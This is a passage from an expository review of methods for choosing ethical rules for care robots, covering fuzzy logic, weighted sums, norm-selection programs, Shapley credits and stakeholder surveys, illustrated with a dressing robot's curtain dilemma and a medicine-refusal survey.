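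The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who refuses treatment. Of the four domains, this one is closest to the curtain problem, because it is a conflict between autonomy and the patient's good. Anderson and Anderson think that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. By that standard, the method would be of little use for the hardest robot rules, though it would help a team identify them.

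Three verdicts about the curtains would be enough to select candidate 4: the robot should refuse a calm undressed user, open the curtains for a highly distressed one, and warn the distressed user first. These verdicts would not establish the principle behind them, because at least two principles fit equally well. One has the robot refuse calm users to protect their privacy. Another does not involve privacy and favours whichever action comes with more explanation, as long as psychological health is at most 1 point worse. The team could tell these principles apart only by asking about a robot that refuses without explaining itself.

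### Fuzzy logic

All these methods assume that the robot can identify which situation it is in, but "undressed" and "highly distressed" are matters of degree. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, by Ziba Assadi and Paola Inverardi, handles this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1.

In their version of candidate 3, the user sets how much each type of garment counts towards being dressed. A top counts 0.4, a skirt or trousers 0.5, a robe 0.8 and a full dress 1. The robot adds up the values of the different types worn and compares the sum with a threshold the user has chosen, here 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers come to 0.9, so the user counts as dressed, while a sock and a hat come to only 0.23. A robe alone just meets the threshold, so putting on a dressing gown would easily resolve the dilemma.

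For distress, the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. It works out how far each reading counts as low, medium or high (or, for age, as young, middle-aged or old). A set of rules links combinations of readings to low, medium or high distress, which count as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The strength of each rule, wᵢ, is the degree to which its least satisfied condition holds. The final distress score is the weighted average

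D* = Σ Dᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the level of distress that rule i indicates. In the worked example D* is 0.635, just over the cutoff of 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user.

Assadi and Inverardi justify the cutoff by saying that high distress dominates above 0.6, but their formula doesn't guarantee this. If only medium and high rules apply, a score of 0.635 means the medium ones have 55% of the weight. With a cutoff of 0.65, halfway between medium and high, the robot would refuse the same person.

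The readings are also questionable, because in the example for a 40-year-old, a heart rate begins to count as high only above 153 beats a minute, which someone who is upset but sitting still will rarely reach. The paper contains one worked example and no trial with users.

The calculation in Assadi and Inverardi's method grades the user's clothes and distress. It doesn't measure how much privacy or autonomy anyone loses, although they present the method as balancing privacy against autonomy and health. Whoever wrote the distress exception and set the cutoff decided that balance. Fuzzy logic can help a robot decide which row of the tag table applies, and the cutoff affects how many cases fall in the distressed row, but a team can't use fuzzy logic to determine which candidate rule is best.

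### Values without a common scale

The deeper objection to a weighted sum is that privacy and autonomy have no common unit. We can compare two losses of privacy, or two losses of autonomy, but there may be no fact about how many points of privacy equal a point of autonomy.

The philosopher Joseph Raz called two options incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. If the two were equal, any improvement to one would make it better than the other, but often it doesn't. For example, someone who can't decide between a career in law and one in music won't necessarily choose law because the salary goes up by a few pounds.

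The curtain scores fail this test. With equal weights, candidates 1 and 3 tie at 0.30. Candidate 4 is candidate 3 plus a warning, so it scores 0.40 and beats candidate 1. Yet a person who can't decide whether the robot should obey a calm, undressed user has no reason to be swayed by a warning that only distressed users hear. That person is undecided between candidates 1 and 3 but doesn't consider them equally good, so the equal scores misrepresent that person's view.

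The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes between two things lacking a common unit and their being impossible to compare. She argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equal, and she calls such options "on a par". People can therefore still make a reasoned choice between options that they can't measure on a common scale.

Townsend and colleagues similarly say that people can judge reasonably without a single scale, and they describe the weights of competing reasons as metaphorical. This is a good defence of having stakeholders discuss a case and write an exception, but not of using a weighted sum, which needs the weights to be actual numbers. They also accept that ranking may not always be possible, and that we may have to live with some deep moral conflicts.

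The objection doesn't apply to dominance, which compares privacy only with privacy and autonomy only with autonomy. It barely applies to the limit on severe harm. Using −3 as the limit for every value does suggest that severe harms to different values are equally serious, but the team can avoid that by setting a separate limit for each value. Strict priority needs no common unit, but it does need a ranking, which anyone who thinks two values are incomparable will also reject. It also uses averages, which assume that a tag of −3 is three times as bad as −1 on the same value. The weighted sum makes that assumption too, and is the only one of the four methods that also needs an exchange rate between values.

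Every choice implies an exchange rate, as a defender of weights can point out. With the other weights at 1, a team that picks candidate 4 over candidate 2 acts as if privacy's weight were less than 1.5 above autonomy's. But that range is wide, and the same team's choice at another window may reasonably imply a different one. It seems best to treat a weight as a record of what a team has decided for one context rather than a measurement of something it has discovered.

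### False precision

People who accept weights in principle can still object that the numbers look more exact than the evidence behind them. Balsa (2023), in *Technocracy, pseudoscience & performative compliance*, raises this objection to a privacy risk method from NIST, the US standards agency. For each problem, an analyst rates the likelihood and each type of impact from 1 to 10, adds up the impacts and multiplies the sum by the likelihood. The analyst then adds up the results for all the problems. A loss of trust rated 7 and a loss of autonomy rated 5, for example, make an impact of 12. Balsa points out that there is no evidence that such losses can be added like this, or that a 5 for dignity is as bad as a 5 for liberty, and calls the resulting assessments pseudoscientific.

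Privacy harms are especially unlikely to be additive. Balsa cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that a date of birth, a gender or a US postcode alone rarely identifies anyone, but the three together can identify up to 87% of people. Two robot rules that each score −1 for privacy, such as one that logs when the user gets dressed and another that logs when the house is empty, could be much worse together than −2.

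The same criticism applies to the curtain scores. They are given to two decimal places, although the tags come from a scale with three grades of severity and the share of distressed users is a guess. Candidate 4's lead over candidate 3 amounts to one doubtful point in a tenth of cases. Publishing the average for each value alongside the total would at least show readers what the total leaves out. Rounding to the nearest whole number would show how little separates the candidates, since all four round to zero with equal weights.

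Balsa is also concerned that NIST's method lets an organisation decide what counts as the system, who counts as a typical user and which scale to use, so one that wants a particular answer can usually get it. Balsa still sees some value in the exercise for prompting discussion. A robot maker has similar freedom over the list of values, the baseline, the shares and the weights. It should settle all of these in writing before anyone calculates a score. Otherwise, if the weights start out equal, a maker that prefers candidate 1 can get that result by raising the weight of autonomy from 1 to 1.03.

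## Choosing a rule set from a large pool of rules

A team can compare four curtain rules by hand, but a whole robot has many more rules. If the team can include or leave out each of n rules, there are 2ⁿ possible rule sets. The dressing robot's 31 rules would give about 2.1 billion sets, which would take 68 years to check at one per second. Scoring each rule separately and keeping the best isn't enough, because those rules may contradict or repeat each other, and together they may cost more than the team can spend.

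Researchers who study multi-agent systems, where many people or programs interact under common rules, call this problem norm selection. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) aimed to help public authorities choose among citizens' proposals, of which Madrid's website alone had more than two thousand.

### How rules relate to one another

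Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues define three relations between rules. The examples here are for the dressing robot:

- Exclusivity: the two rules are incompatible, as with "always open the curtains on request" and "refuse if the user is undressed".
- Substitutability: either rule can replace the other, as with a spoken warning and a warning on the touch screen.
- Generalisation: one rule covers everything the other does. "Tell the user whenever software analyses them" generalises "tell the user when software reads their emotions".

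A rule set is called sound if it contains no pair of exclusive or substitutable rules and no general rule alongside a more specific version of it. It also can't contain every specific version of a general rule, because together they would amount to the general rule. Excluding substitutes keeps a law code short, but a robot may need both a spoken warning and a second one in case the user doesn't hear the first. A robot team should therefore mark two rules as substitutable only if it wants just one of them.

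The method enforces only the relations that someone has recorded. In the paper's example, an airport has five possible border rules: everyone may cross freely, everyone must register a passport, everyone must fill in a form, locals must fill in a form, and visitors must fill in a form. Free crossing is marked as exclusive with the passport rule and the form rule for everyone, but not with the form rules for locals and visitors. As a result, two of the four largest sound sets allow some travellers to cross freely but also require them to fill in a form. A later version of the example marks free crossing as exclusive with every other rule.

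Logical conflict checks can find many of these relations, but some conflicts involve more than two rules. The robot in the earlier example had to call support after a fall, unlock the door after calling, and keep the door locked. It can obey any two of these rules but not all three, so a list of incompatible pairs would miss the conflict.

### Selection as a linear program

A linear program maximises a weighted total while keeping other weighted totals within limits. Here each rule i has a variable xᵢ, which is 1 if the team includes the rule and 0 if it doesn't. (Because the variables must be 0 or 1, this is strictly an integer program.)

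Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues score each rule on three criteria. Its representation power, rᵢ, reflects how many of the proposed rules it stands for, including those it generalises. Its cost, cᵢ, can include political trouble as well as money. Its value support, uᵢ, comes from ranking the values. The lowest value is worth 1, and every other value is worth 1 more than all the values below it combined, which gives 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. A rule's support is the sum for the values it promotes. The program then maximises

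(w_r / R) Σ rᵢxᵢ + w_c (y − (1/b) Σ cᵢxᵢ) + (w_v / V) Σ uᵢxᵢ,

where b is the budget, R and V put the criteria on similar scales, and the three weights w add up to 1. The term y is 1 if the set contains any rules and 0 if it is empty, so an empty set gets no credit for costing nothing. The constraints are:

| Requirement | Constraint |
|---|---|
| include each rule fully or not at all | xᵢ = 0 or 1 |
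| no exclusive or substitutable pair | xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 |
| no rule alongside one it generalises | xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 |
| not all k specific versions of a general rule | sum of their x ≤ k − 1 |
| stay within the budget | Σ cᵢxᵢ ≤ b |
| keep a rule already in force | xᵢ = 1 |

A team can add others, such as "call + unlock + keep locked ≤ 2" for the three-way conflict after a fall.

Choosing a rule set from a large pool is an NP-hard problem, but existing solvers can discard large groups of rule sets without checking each one. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, ran 27,000 artificial problems. The hardest took about 1.6 seconds with 500 rules, 7 seconds with 1,000 and 280 seconds with 5,000. In further tests, adding values increased the median time by at most 14% for 5,000 rules. Computing time is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle for a robot with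 a few dozen rules.

Representation power makes sense for citizens' proposals because adopting more of them satisfies more people. For a robot, it would reward adding unnecessary rules, as counting impact tags does, so a design team should probably give it a weight of zero.

### Five rules and a budget

Suppose the dressing robot's team is choosing among five rules. Each rule's benefit combines its effects on all the values, and its cost covers engineering and equipment. The numbers are invented.

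| Rule | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| close the curtains when dressing the user (c) | 3 | 2 |
| refuse to open them if the user is undressed (r) | 4 | 4 |
| always obey a request to open them (o) | 4 | 1 |
| disclose emotion recognition (d) | 3 | 2 |
| collect minimum data (m) | 2 | 3 |

Refusing is expensive because the robot has to recognise that someone is undressed. It is also exclusive with always obeying. With a budget of 8, the program is to maximise

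3c + 4r + 4o + 3d + 2m

subject to 2c + 4r + o + 2d + 3m ≤ 8 and r + o ≤ 1, with every variable 0 or 1.

Of the 32 possible sets, eight are excluded because they contain both refusing and obeying, and another three because they exceed the budget. The best of the remaining 21 has every rule except refusing. It scores 12 and uses the whole budget of 8. The best set with refusing consists of closing, refusing and disclosing. It also uses the whole budget but scores only 10.

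Obeying wins because it is cheaper than refusing, which leaves enough money for the data rule. The two rules have the same benefit, and with an unlimited budget, either one plus the other three rules would score 12. If a team published only the winning set, readers would not see that cost decided the result and might think the team had judged autonomy to matter more than privacy.

If the benefit of refusing rises to 7, the best set becomes closing, refusing and disclosing, with a score of 13. The two sets tie when the benefit is 6. With a budget of 11, which covers refusal and the three other compatible rules, the best set includes refusal if its benefit is above 4. The budget, which the finance department set, may therefore determine whether the robot exposes an undressed user.

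The recorded conflicts affect the choice just as much. If the team tightens the closing rule so that the curtains must stay closed until the user is dressed, that rule becomes incompatible with always obeying. With the original benefits, the best set is then closing, refusing and disclosing, which scores 10, while obeying, disclosing and minimum data scores 9.

So far cost has only been a limit, but the formula of Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues also subtracts it from the score. If the team divides benefits by their total of 16, divides costs by the budget of 8 and weights them equally, the highest-scoring set contains only the rule about obeying, because every other rule's share of the budget is larger than its share of the total benefit. That set omits the disclosure of emotion recognition, which the law may require. The team can prevent this omission by fixing d = 1, as for a rule already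 in force. In the airport example, free crossing similarly scores highest on its own because it costs nothing. For a robot, using cost only as a limit seems better, because subtracting it lets a saving offset a harm to the user even when there is money to prevent that harm.

### Ranking rule sets without numbers

Numerical benefits such as 3 and 4 are hard to justify, and deriving them from a ranking of values can produce a result that contradicts the ranking. *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) shows this with a seven-rule version of the airport example. The authority ranks free movement above safety, so free movement is worth 2 and safety is worth 1. Free crossing scores 2, but the three safety rules (showing a passport, passing a security check and filling in a form) score 1 each, so together they outscore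 it even though safety ranks lower.

Their alternative uses only the order of the values and a yes-or-no judgement of whether each rule promotes each value. It has three steps:

1. Group the rules by the value they promote, and rank the groups in the same order as the values.
2. Rank the individual rules. A rule that promotes the top value comes before one that promotes only lower values.
3. Rank the rule sets. The set with more rules from the top class wins, and the next class breaks ties.

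The second step uses lex-cel, a method from social choice theory, and the third step reverses the idea. Seven rules give 128 possible sets, but a linear program can produce the same order without listing them if each rule's weight is 1 more than the total weight of all the rules in lower classes. At the airport, free crossing gets a weight of 7 and the six safety rules get 1 each, so free crossing outweighs all six combined.

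These weights give strict priority to rules for higher-ranked values, so a single rule for the top value outweighs any number of rules for lower ones, however little that rule achieves. The weights don't show how much more one value matters than another.

Another difficulty is that the method doesn't record how much privacy each rule protects. In the dressing robot example, suppose closing, refusing and minimum data promote privacy, obeying promotes autonomy and disclosure promotes transparency, and the team ranks the values in that order. Each privacy rule then has a weight of 4, obeying has 2 and disclosure has 1. Without a budget, the best set includes refusal. With the budget of 8, the program again selects everything except refusal, by 11 to 9, so the robot opens the curtains on an undressed user even though the team put privacy first. Closing and minimum data together get the same privacy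 weight as closing and refusing, because each pair contains two privacy rules.

It also doesn't record the harm a rule does to a value. For example, it counts always obeying as a rule that supports autonomy, but doesn't record how that rule affects privacy. Serramia and colleagues leave such effects for future work. This is a serious gap for anyone choosing between rules that each help one value and damage another.

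The 2018 paper does include harm, with support ranging from −1 to +1, but its airport example contains an error. Free crossing gets +1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and the other rules get the opposite. The reported best sets combine free crossing with one of the narrower forms. Under the paper's formula, the narrower form cancels out the support from free crossing, so free crossing by itself should rank first. The scaling factor V is also a problem. It is the sum of all the rules' support, which is negative here, so dividing by it would reverse the order. A team whose rules have many harmful effects needs a different factor, such as the sum of the absolute values.

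Serramia and colleagues also allow for values that people can't rank against each other, but they assign the worth of each value partly at random to prevent ties. If a team couldn't rank privacy against autonomy, chance could decide which counted for more. It would be better to solve the program under both orders and see whether the answer changes.

### Measuring values in simulated outcomes

All these methods assume that the values a rule promotes are already known. Another group of methods measures a rule's effects by simulating what happens when people follow it. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, represent values as preferences and define how well a norm aligns with a value. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, use this idea to search for good rules.

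The designer writes a function f_v that grades any state of the simulated world from −1, where the state strongly opposes value v, to +1, where it strongly promotes it. The alignment of a rule set N with v is the average grade of the final state over many simulated runs:

Algn(N, v) = E[f_v(final state under N)].

The test case is a society of 200 agents who pay tax into a common fund, which grows by 5% and then goes back to them. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The four rules have 12 adjustable numbers in total: the tax rates for five wealth groups, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most 50%) and the fine.

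Equality is 1 minus twice the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. Fairness is high if the evaders end up in the poorest fifth. This definition is narrow because it ignores what happens to everyone who paid.

The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 100 random settings, repeatedly blends pairs of good ones and keeps the best five from each round. It scores each setting on 500 runs of ten steps. Montes and Sierra searched for each value separately, for the product of the two (with a correction when both are negative), and for the setting whose lower score was as high as possible:

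| The search maximised | Equality | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| equality | 0.95 | −0.28 |
| fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| the product | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| the lower of the two | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The setting for equality left most evaders among the richest agents. Compared with maximising the product, maximising the lower score reduced fairness by 0.14 and raised equality by only 0.03. The table makes this trade-off easier to see, but choosing between those two settings is still an ethical decision. Montes and Sierra call the settings optimal, but the search could stop once a score passed 0.9, so there may be better ones.

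This approach would suit the numbers inside a robot's rules, such as how long it must respect a refusal of help after a fall. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, Renan de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) also uses evolutionary search, for several values at once. But grading only the final state would be a mistake for the curtains, because a user who is dressed by the end of the morning could still have been visible from the street, undressed, for ten minutes. Montes and Sierra mention that a designer could instead grade every state along the way and take the average or the minimum. The minimum would reflect the exposure, but the average could barely change if the morning were long enough.

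### Crediting individual rules

Once a search has found a good rule set, the designers may want to know which rules make it good. Removing one rule and measuring the drop in alignment can mislead, because a rule's effect may depend on which others are present. Montes and Sierra use the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, which they first applied to norms in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*. A rule's Shapley value is the average change in alignment when that rule is added, taken over every possible order of adding the rules one at a time.

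Suppose a simulation of the dressing robot gives these invented scores for privacy:

| Rules in force | Alignment with privacy |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.2 |
| closing only | 0.8 |
| always obeying only | 0.0 |
| both | 0.3 |

Closing adds 0.6 if it is added first and 0.3 if it is added after obeying, so its Shapley value is 0.45. Obeying subtracts 0.2 if it is added first and 0.5 if it is added after closing, so its Shapley value is −0.35. The two values sum to the overall change of +0.10. From that total alone, someone might conclude that the two rules have little effect on privacy.

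In the tax society, removing a rule means setting its numbers so that it has no effect, for instance by reducing the fine to zero. The credits for the settings found by the first three searches were:

| Rule | Equality | Fairness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| sharing out the fund | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| chance of being caught | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

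The tax rates account for nearly all of the improvement in equality. For fairness, how the fund is shared out matters about as much as catching and fining evaders, because the rules send money to groups that contain few evaders. Each column should add up to the improvement over having no rules. The first two do, but the third adds up to 0.83 and the paper gives the improvement as 0.88, a gap too large to be explained by rounding.

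Tax rates may still affect the product even though their credit is zero. Montes and Sierra found that adding a rule never reduced alignment under the equality setting, but sometimes did under the other two. The tax rates could therefore raise alignment in some combinations of rules and lower it in others, with the effects averaging to zero. A team that deleted a rule because its credit was zero might see alignment change unexpectedly.

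Exact credits also take a lot of computation. Four rules have only 16 combinations to simulate, but 31 rules have the original 2.1 billion. For a full robot, a team would have to estimate the credits from a random sample of orders.

### Independent effects and known scores

The linear programs add up the rules' scores, so they assume that a rule does the same good whatever else is in the set. This assumption fails for closing the curtains, because if the robot always obeys, the user can have them opened again a moment later, perhaps without noticing the people outside. If closing therefore loses 2 of its 3 points of benefit when combined with always obeying, the winning set's score in the five-rule example falls from 12 to 10, tying with the set of closing, refusing and disclosing. If closing loses all 3 points, the set with refusing wins.

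A team can include this effect by adding a variable that is 1 only when both rules are in the set, and attaching a penalty to it. The program stays linear. But 31 rules form 465 pairs, and somebody would have to judge each one, even before considering groups of three. It would be more practical to judge only pairs of rules that share a trigger, a device or a value.

Exclusivity also fits robot rules imperfectly. Refusing and obeying conflict only when the user is undressed, and people usually settle such conflicts by adding an "unless" clause instead of dropping a rule. The program can't add that clause, so Candidates 3 and 4, which treat calm and distressed users differently, would have to be in the pool as separate rules, marked as exclusive with the others. The simulation method has the same limit because it only adjusts numbers in rules that someone has already written.

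The other assumption is that the scores are known. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, a later paper by Serramia and several colleagues, notes that researchers often use functions that score how far a norm promotes a value, but typically overlook how to define them mathematically. For a robot, the right score also depends on the window, as the impact tags did. Montes and Sierra replace the assumed scores with measured ones, but a designer still has to choose the function that defines each value and build the simulated people. In the tax society, these people either always pay or always try to evade, whereas a user who has just heard a robot refuse is harder to model.

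*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) try to learn the values of whole societies instead of assuming them. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does the same for individual agents. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behavior. Learned priorities could replace the ranking or weights that a design team would otherwise make up. But even if the team knew how much people care about privacy, it would still have to work out how much privacy the curtain-closing rule protects when the robot will reopen the curtains on request.

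## Asking stakeholders which rules they prefer

The severities and weights in the curtain example are invented, and a team that wants real ones has to ask people. Some of its questions will be factual. *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026) reports interviews with 14 carers and practitioners about a robot for people with dementia who lose track of the time or place. One professional carer said that trying to reorient residents can overwhelm them and make their behaviour difficult. This matters for candidates 2, 3 and 4, under which the robot refuses a calm user and explains that they are undressed. The explanation has a plus in the tag table, but someone with dementia may hear it as a correction. Another carer thought people would take a correction better from a computer than from carers who correct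 them all the time. The team could try a prototype to find out which carer is right.

Stakeholders also judge salience, which prototypes cannot measure. A nurse probably knows better than most people how often a refusal causes distress, but has no special knowledge of how much an adult should mind being seen from a bus stop.

The remaining reason to ask stakeholders is legitimacy. People who have to live with a rule have a claim to a say in it, even if the team would have chosen the same rule without them. Surveying people the rule won't affect can't meet that claim, even if the survey measures public opinion accurately.

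### Who is missing

Researchers often wait until last to consult the people a care robot serves, if they consult them at all. The 2026 interviews included seven family or professional carers and seven practitioners, such as nurses and an occupational therapist, but nobody with dementia. *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2025) describes an earlier robot that leads mental exercises at home. The researchers consulted 16 carers and professionals, and five people with dementia joined to test the prototype. These five enjoyed using it, but its speech recognition often failed to recognize what they said. Involving them earlier might have exposed the problem. The dressing robot would be just as vulnerable, because every curtain rule starts with a spoken request.

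Carers can speak for people with dementia to some extent, but they have interests of their own. One mental health practitioner in the 2026 interviews hoped a robot could get someone back to bed at night without disturbing the carer. An exhausted carer would welcome that, but the person with dementia might want to sit up for an hour.

Relatives and visitors are easy to forget because they don't use the robot. For *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) consulted 23 people at a Swiss nursing home about a robot that would fetch residents for therapy. The group included three relatives and two bystanders as well as residents, caregivers and therapists. The relatives objected to the robot having information about residents' families because that information was partly about them.

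Care staff take part in most nursing-home studies but are scarce in online surveys. The research as a whole also covers a narrow range of people. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) reviews 43 papers on values and social robots. Only three involved people such as parents, teachers or caretakers alongside the robot's users. The papers' authors were based in North America and Western Europe, as were most participants, with some in Brazil and China.

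Including stakeholders in a study doesn't ensure that they can say what they think. Zhong and Schmiedel held a focus group with three residents while a member of the care staff was present. The residents may have needed the support, but people can be reluctant to criticise care in front of someone who provides it. The researchers did demonstrate the proposed behaviour with a real robot, which takes less memory and imagination to follow than a written scenario. A team could do the same for people with dementia and watch their reactions as well as asking questions.

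### Five ways of asking

| Method | Cost | Known bias | What it yields |
|---|---|---|---|
| workshop | an hour and a half or more per group, plus the analysis | the organisers' topics steer the discussion | concerns and reasons |
| rating behaviour in short scenarios | low; results within days | people fill in missing details differently | limits on what the robot may do |
| paired choices between rules | low per answer, but needs many answers | people change their minds on close calls | a ranking and weights |
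| direct weighting of values | a few minutes per person | people call everything important | a ranking or weights |
| deliberation | high; needs a facilitator and often several meetings | confident or senior people dominate | reasons, and sometimes an agreed rule |

Workshops are good at finding concerns that the team has missed, but they don't show how much each one matters. *Responsible Service Robots* (Van der Schoor, El Miri and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops in Brussels on robots for city services. Participants raised concerns including surveillance, job losses and vandalism, and found that robots with quick movements seemed unpredictable. Of the 40 participants, half were civil servants, 35% came from industry and 15% from universities. Nobody seems to have attended simply as a citizen, although one workshop was about citizens' needs.

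The organisers' materials also affect what people talk about. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025) describes three workshops in which 22 people filled in a form about robots for well-being. The form covers physical safety, data security, transparency, equality, emotions and whether the robot enforces behaviour. It doesn't cover bodily privacy, so a team that used it for the dressing robot might never hear about the curtains.

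*What helps, what hinders?* reports on focus groups about a robot used in group therapy for people with dementia, and sorts the participants' concerns by ethical principle. The concerns under autonomy include the use of people's life stories and respect for anyone who refuses the robot. Those under non-maleficence include deceiving people who don't know that a human is controlling the robot. Such a list would help taggers find missing minus signs, but not set weights.

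The weights produced by direct weighting depend heavily on who assigns them. Zhong and Schmiedel summarise a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and care recipients named ten social values of care robots. Experts from the care and robot industries then ranked the values by comparing them with one another. Care recipients took no part in the ranking, which placed technological innovation near the top and autonomy near the bottom.

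Counting how often people mention a value is an even less reliable way to weight it. Autonomy ranked low in Zhong and Schmiedel's count, but every group put it ahead of care when the two conflicted. It ranked low because it came up mainly when a resident refused therapy, while safety mattered throughout the robot's task.

In deliberation, people hear each other's reasons and try to settle on a rule, as Townsend and colleagues' participants do when they write a defeater. In their focus groups with ethics experts, Abbo and colleagues guarded against dominant speakers by having everyone write down their views before the discussion, so less confident members had already made their points. Attendance can still be a problem, since only six of the 14 experts they invited took part.

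Hearing people's reasons can also lead to a better design. In another study by Kim and colleagues, medical staff thought a fall-detection camera in a bathroom should stop filming when the older person asked, but caregivers thought they needed the monitoring to do their job. The findings led to software that analyses the positions of people's joints and doesn't store the camera data. Knowing only how people weighted dignity and safety would not have led to that solution.

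### How paired choices become weights

Most people find it easier to choose between two actions than to give privacy a number. The Bradley–Terry model converts such choices into weights. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, use it for decisions about kidney transplants, and it works in the same way for the curtains. For any two actions A and B,

log(share choosing A / share choosing B) = Σᵥ wᵥ (tag of A on v − tag of B on v),

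where wᵥ is the weight of value v. Suppose 100 people answer three questions about an undressed user. Their answers are invented, and the tags come from the earlier table. Let a, p, h and e be the weights of autonomy, privacy, psychological health and explainability.

| The user is | First action | Second action | Choose the first | Log of the ratio | Equals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| calm | open | refuse and explain | 40 | −0.41 | 4(a − p) + h − e |
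| highly distressed | open | refuse and explain | 90 | 2.20 | 4(a − p) + 6h − e |
| highly distressed | warn, then open | open | 60 | 0.41 | e |

The last row gives e = 0.41. Subtracting the first row from the second gives 5h = 2.60, so h = 0.52. The first row then gives a − p = −0.13, which means privacy weighs 0.13 more than autonomy.

The team can't tell from the answers how much privacy and autonomy each weigh, because their tags are always opposite. Weights of 0.13 and 0 fit the answers as well as 5.13 and 5. To separate the weights, the team has to ask about a case where only one of the two values changes, such as a window with frosted film.

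With these weights, and again assuming that 10% of requests come from distressed users, candidates 1 to 4 score −0.10, 0.04, 0.26 and 0.30. Candidate 4 scores highest, but the three majority verdicts were already enough to select it. The weights are more useful for predicting how stakeholders would answer questions they weren't asked, though those predictions depend on the quality of the tags.

The method also assumes that people would give the same answers if asked again. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking online participants which of two patients should get a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions per session in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the questions appeared in every session. The larger of the two studies analysed 52 people. On three easy questions, they gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three controversial ones, they departed from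 it 12% to 14% of the time (the paper's abstract gives 10% to 18% across both studies). Only five people never changed an answer.

Two models fitted to the same person's answers on different days agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with about 73% for models of two different people. Part of the day-to-day difference comes from the fitting, since even models of a simulated person who followed fixed rules agreed on only 89%. Even so, a person's answers seem to vary from day to day nearly as much as answers vary between people.

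This instability matters less for a group than for an individual, because many of the changes cancel out. If one person in ten on each side of the first curtain question switched, 42 people would choose opening instead of 40, and privacy's lead would fall only from 0.13 to 0.11. But a robot that learned one user's weights from a dozen answers could easily get them wrong. Unstable answers took longer on average and were more common when the person's own weights made the two patients nearly equal. A team could therefore repeat the questions that people answer slowly.

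### What a robot may do when a patient refuses medicine

Vanderelst and Willems's 2020 survey, one of the 43 papers Abbo and colleagues reviewed, is the closest to the dressing robot's problem. Vanderelst and Willems took the role of robot developers and asked people what a care robot may do when a patient, Annie, refuses her medicine, hoping to find rules that nearly everyone accepted.

They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 304 completed the survey. After removing anyone who failed a comprehension check, seemed to be outside the United States or shared an internet address, they kept 223. The median age was 34, and few respondents worked in health care. Each respondent considered 12 possible actions:

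| Actions that may affect privacy | Actions that may affect autonomy |
|---|---|
| do nothing | accept the decision |
| record the refusal for use in an emergency | repeat the request |
| text a trusted person whom Annie chose | refuse her other orders until she takes the medicine |
| text her doctor | take away television, internet and radio |
| text people whom the doctor chose | restrict where she can go |
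| text a fixed list of people | restrain her and give the medicine by force |

Respondents first ranked the actions in each list by how much they violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. They then marked every action they considered permissible in each of eight scenarios. The scenarios differed only in the condition Annie would suffer without the medicine. These conditions were all non-fatal and ranged from mild vision impairment through neck pain and migraine to acute schizophrenia.

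People agreed moderately well about which actions violated autonomy most, and less well about privacy. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.64 for autonomy and 0.37 for privacy. People accepted more intervention when the condition was worse, and the increase was larger for actions that violated privacy. Vanderelst and Willems's regression implies that about 45% would accept the average privacy action for mild vision impairment and 67% for schizophrenia, compared with 32% and 43% for the average autonomy action.

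Agreement was above 75% for about half of the combinations of action and condition. From these, Vanderelst and Willems derived five rules:

- Always repeat the request.
- Never restrain the patient.
- Always do something about a refusal.
- If the condition is severe, record the refusal and tell the doctor, a trusted person or both.
- If the condition is less severe, never constrain the patient's autonomy.

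The five rules are consistent, since a robot could follow them all at once, but they leave a lot open. The fourth rule covers the three most severe conditions and the evidence for the fifth covers the four mildest, so migraine is left out of both. Respondents disagreed about whether the robot may take away Annie's television if she risks severe depression, and about whether it should text her doctor over a mild condition. The third rule adds little, because a robot that always repeats the request is already doing something.

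The rules also have less support than "nearly everyone accepts them" suggests. At 75% agreement, one person in four disagrees. If five rules each had that much support and people's views on them were unrelated, only 24% would accept all five. Views on related rules are probably correlated, so the real figure should be higher, but Vanderelst and Willems don't report it. They also describe the evidence on restraint inconsistently, saying that people rejected it for every condition but then listing it among the actions on which people agreed less when the condition was severe.

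The order of the questions may have affected the answers, because respondents ranked the actions as violations just before judging whether they were permissible. Vanderelst and Willems suggest that people disagreed partly because they imagined different robots, and they expect more agreement about a real robot in a particular place. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

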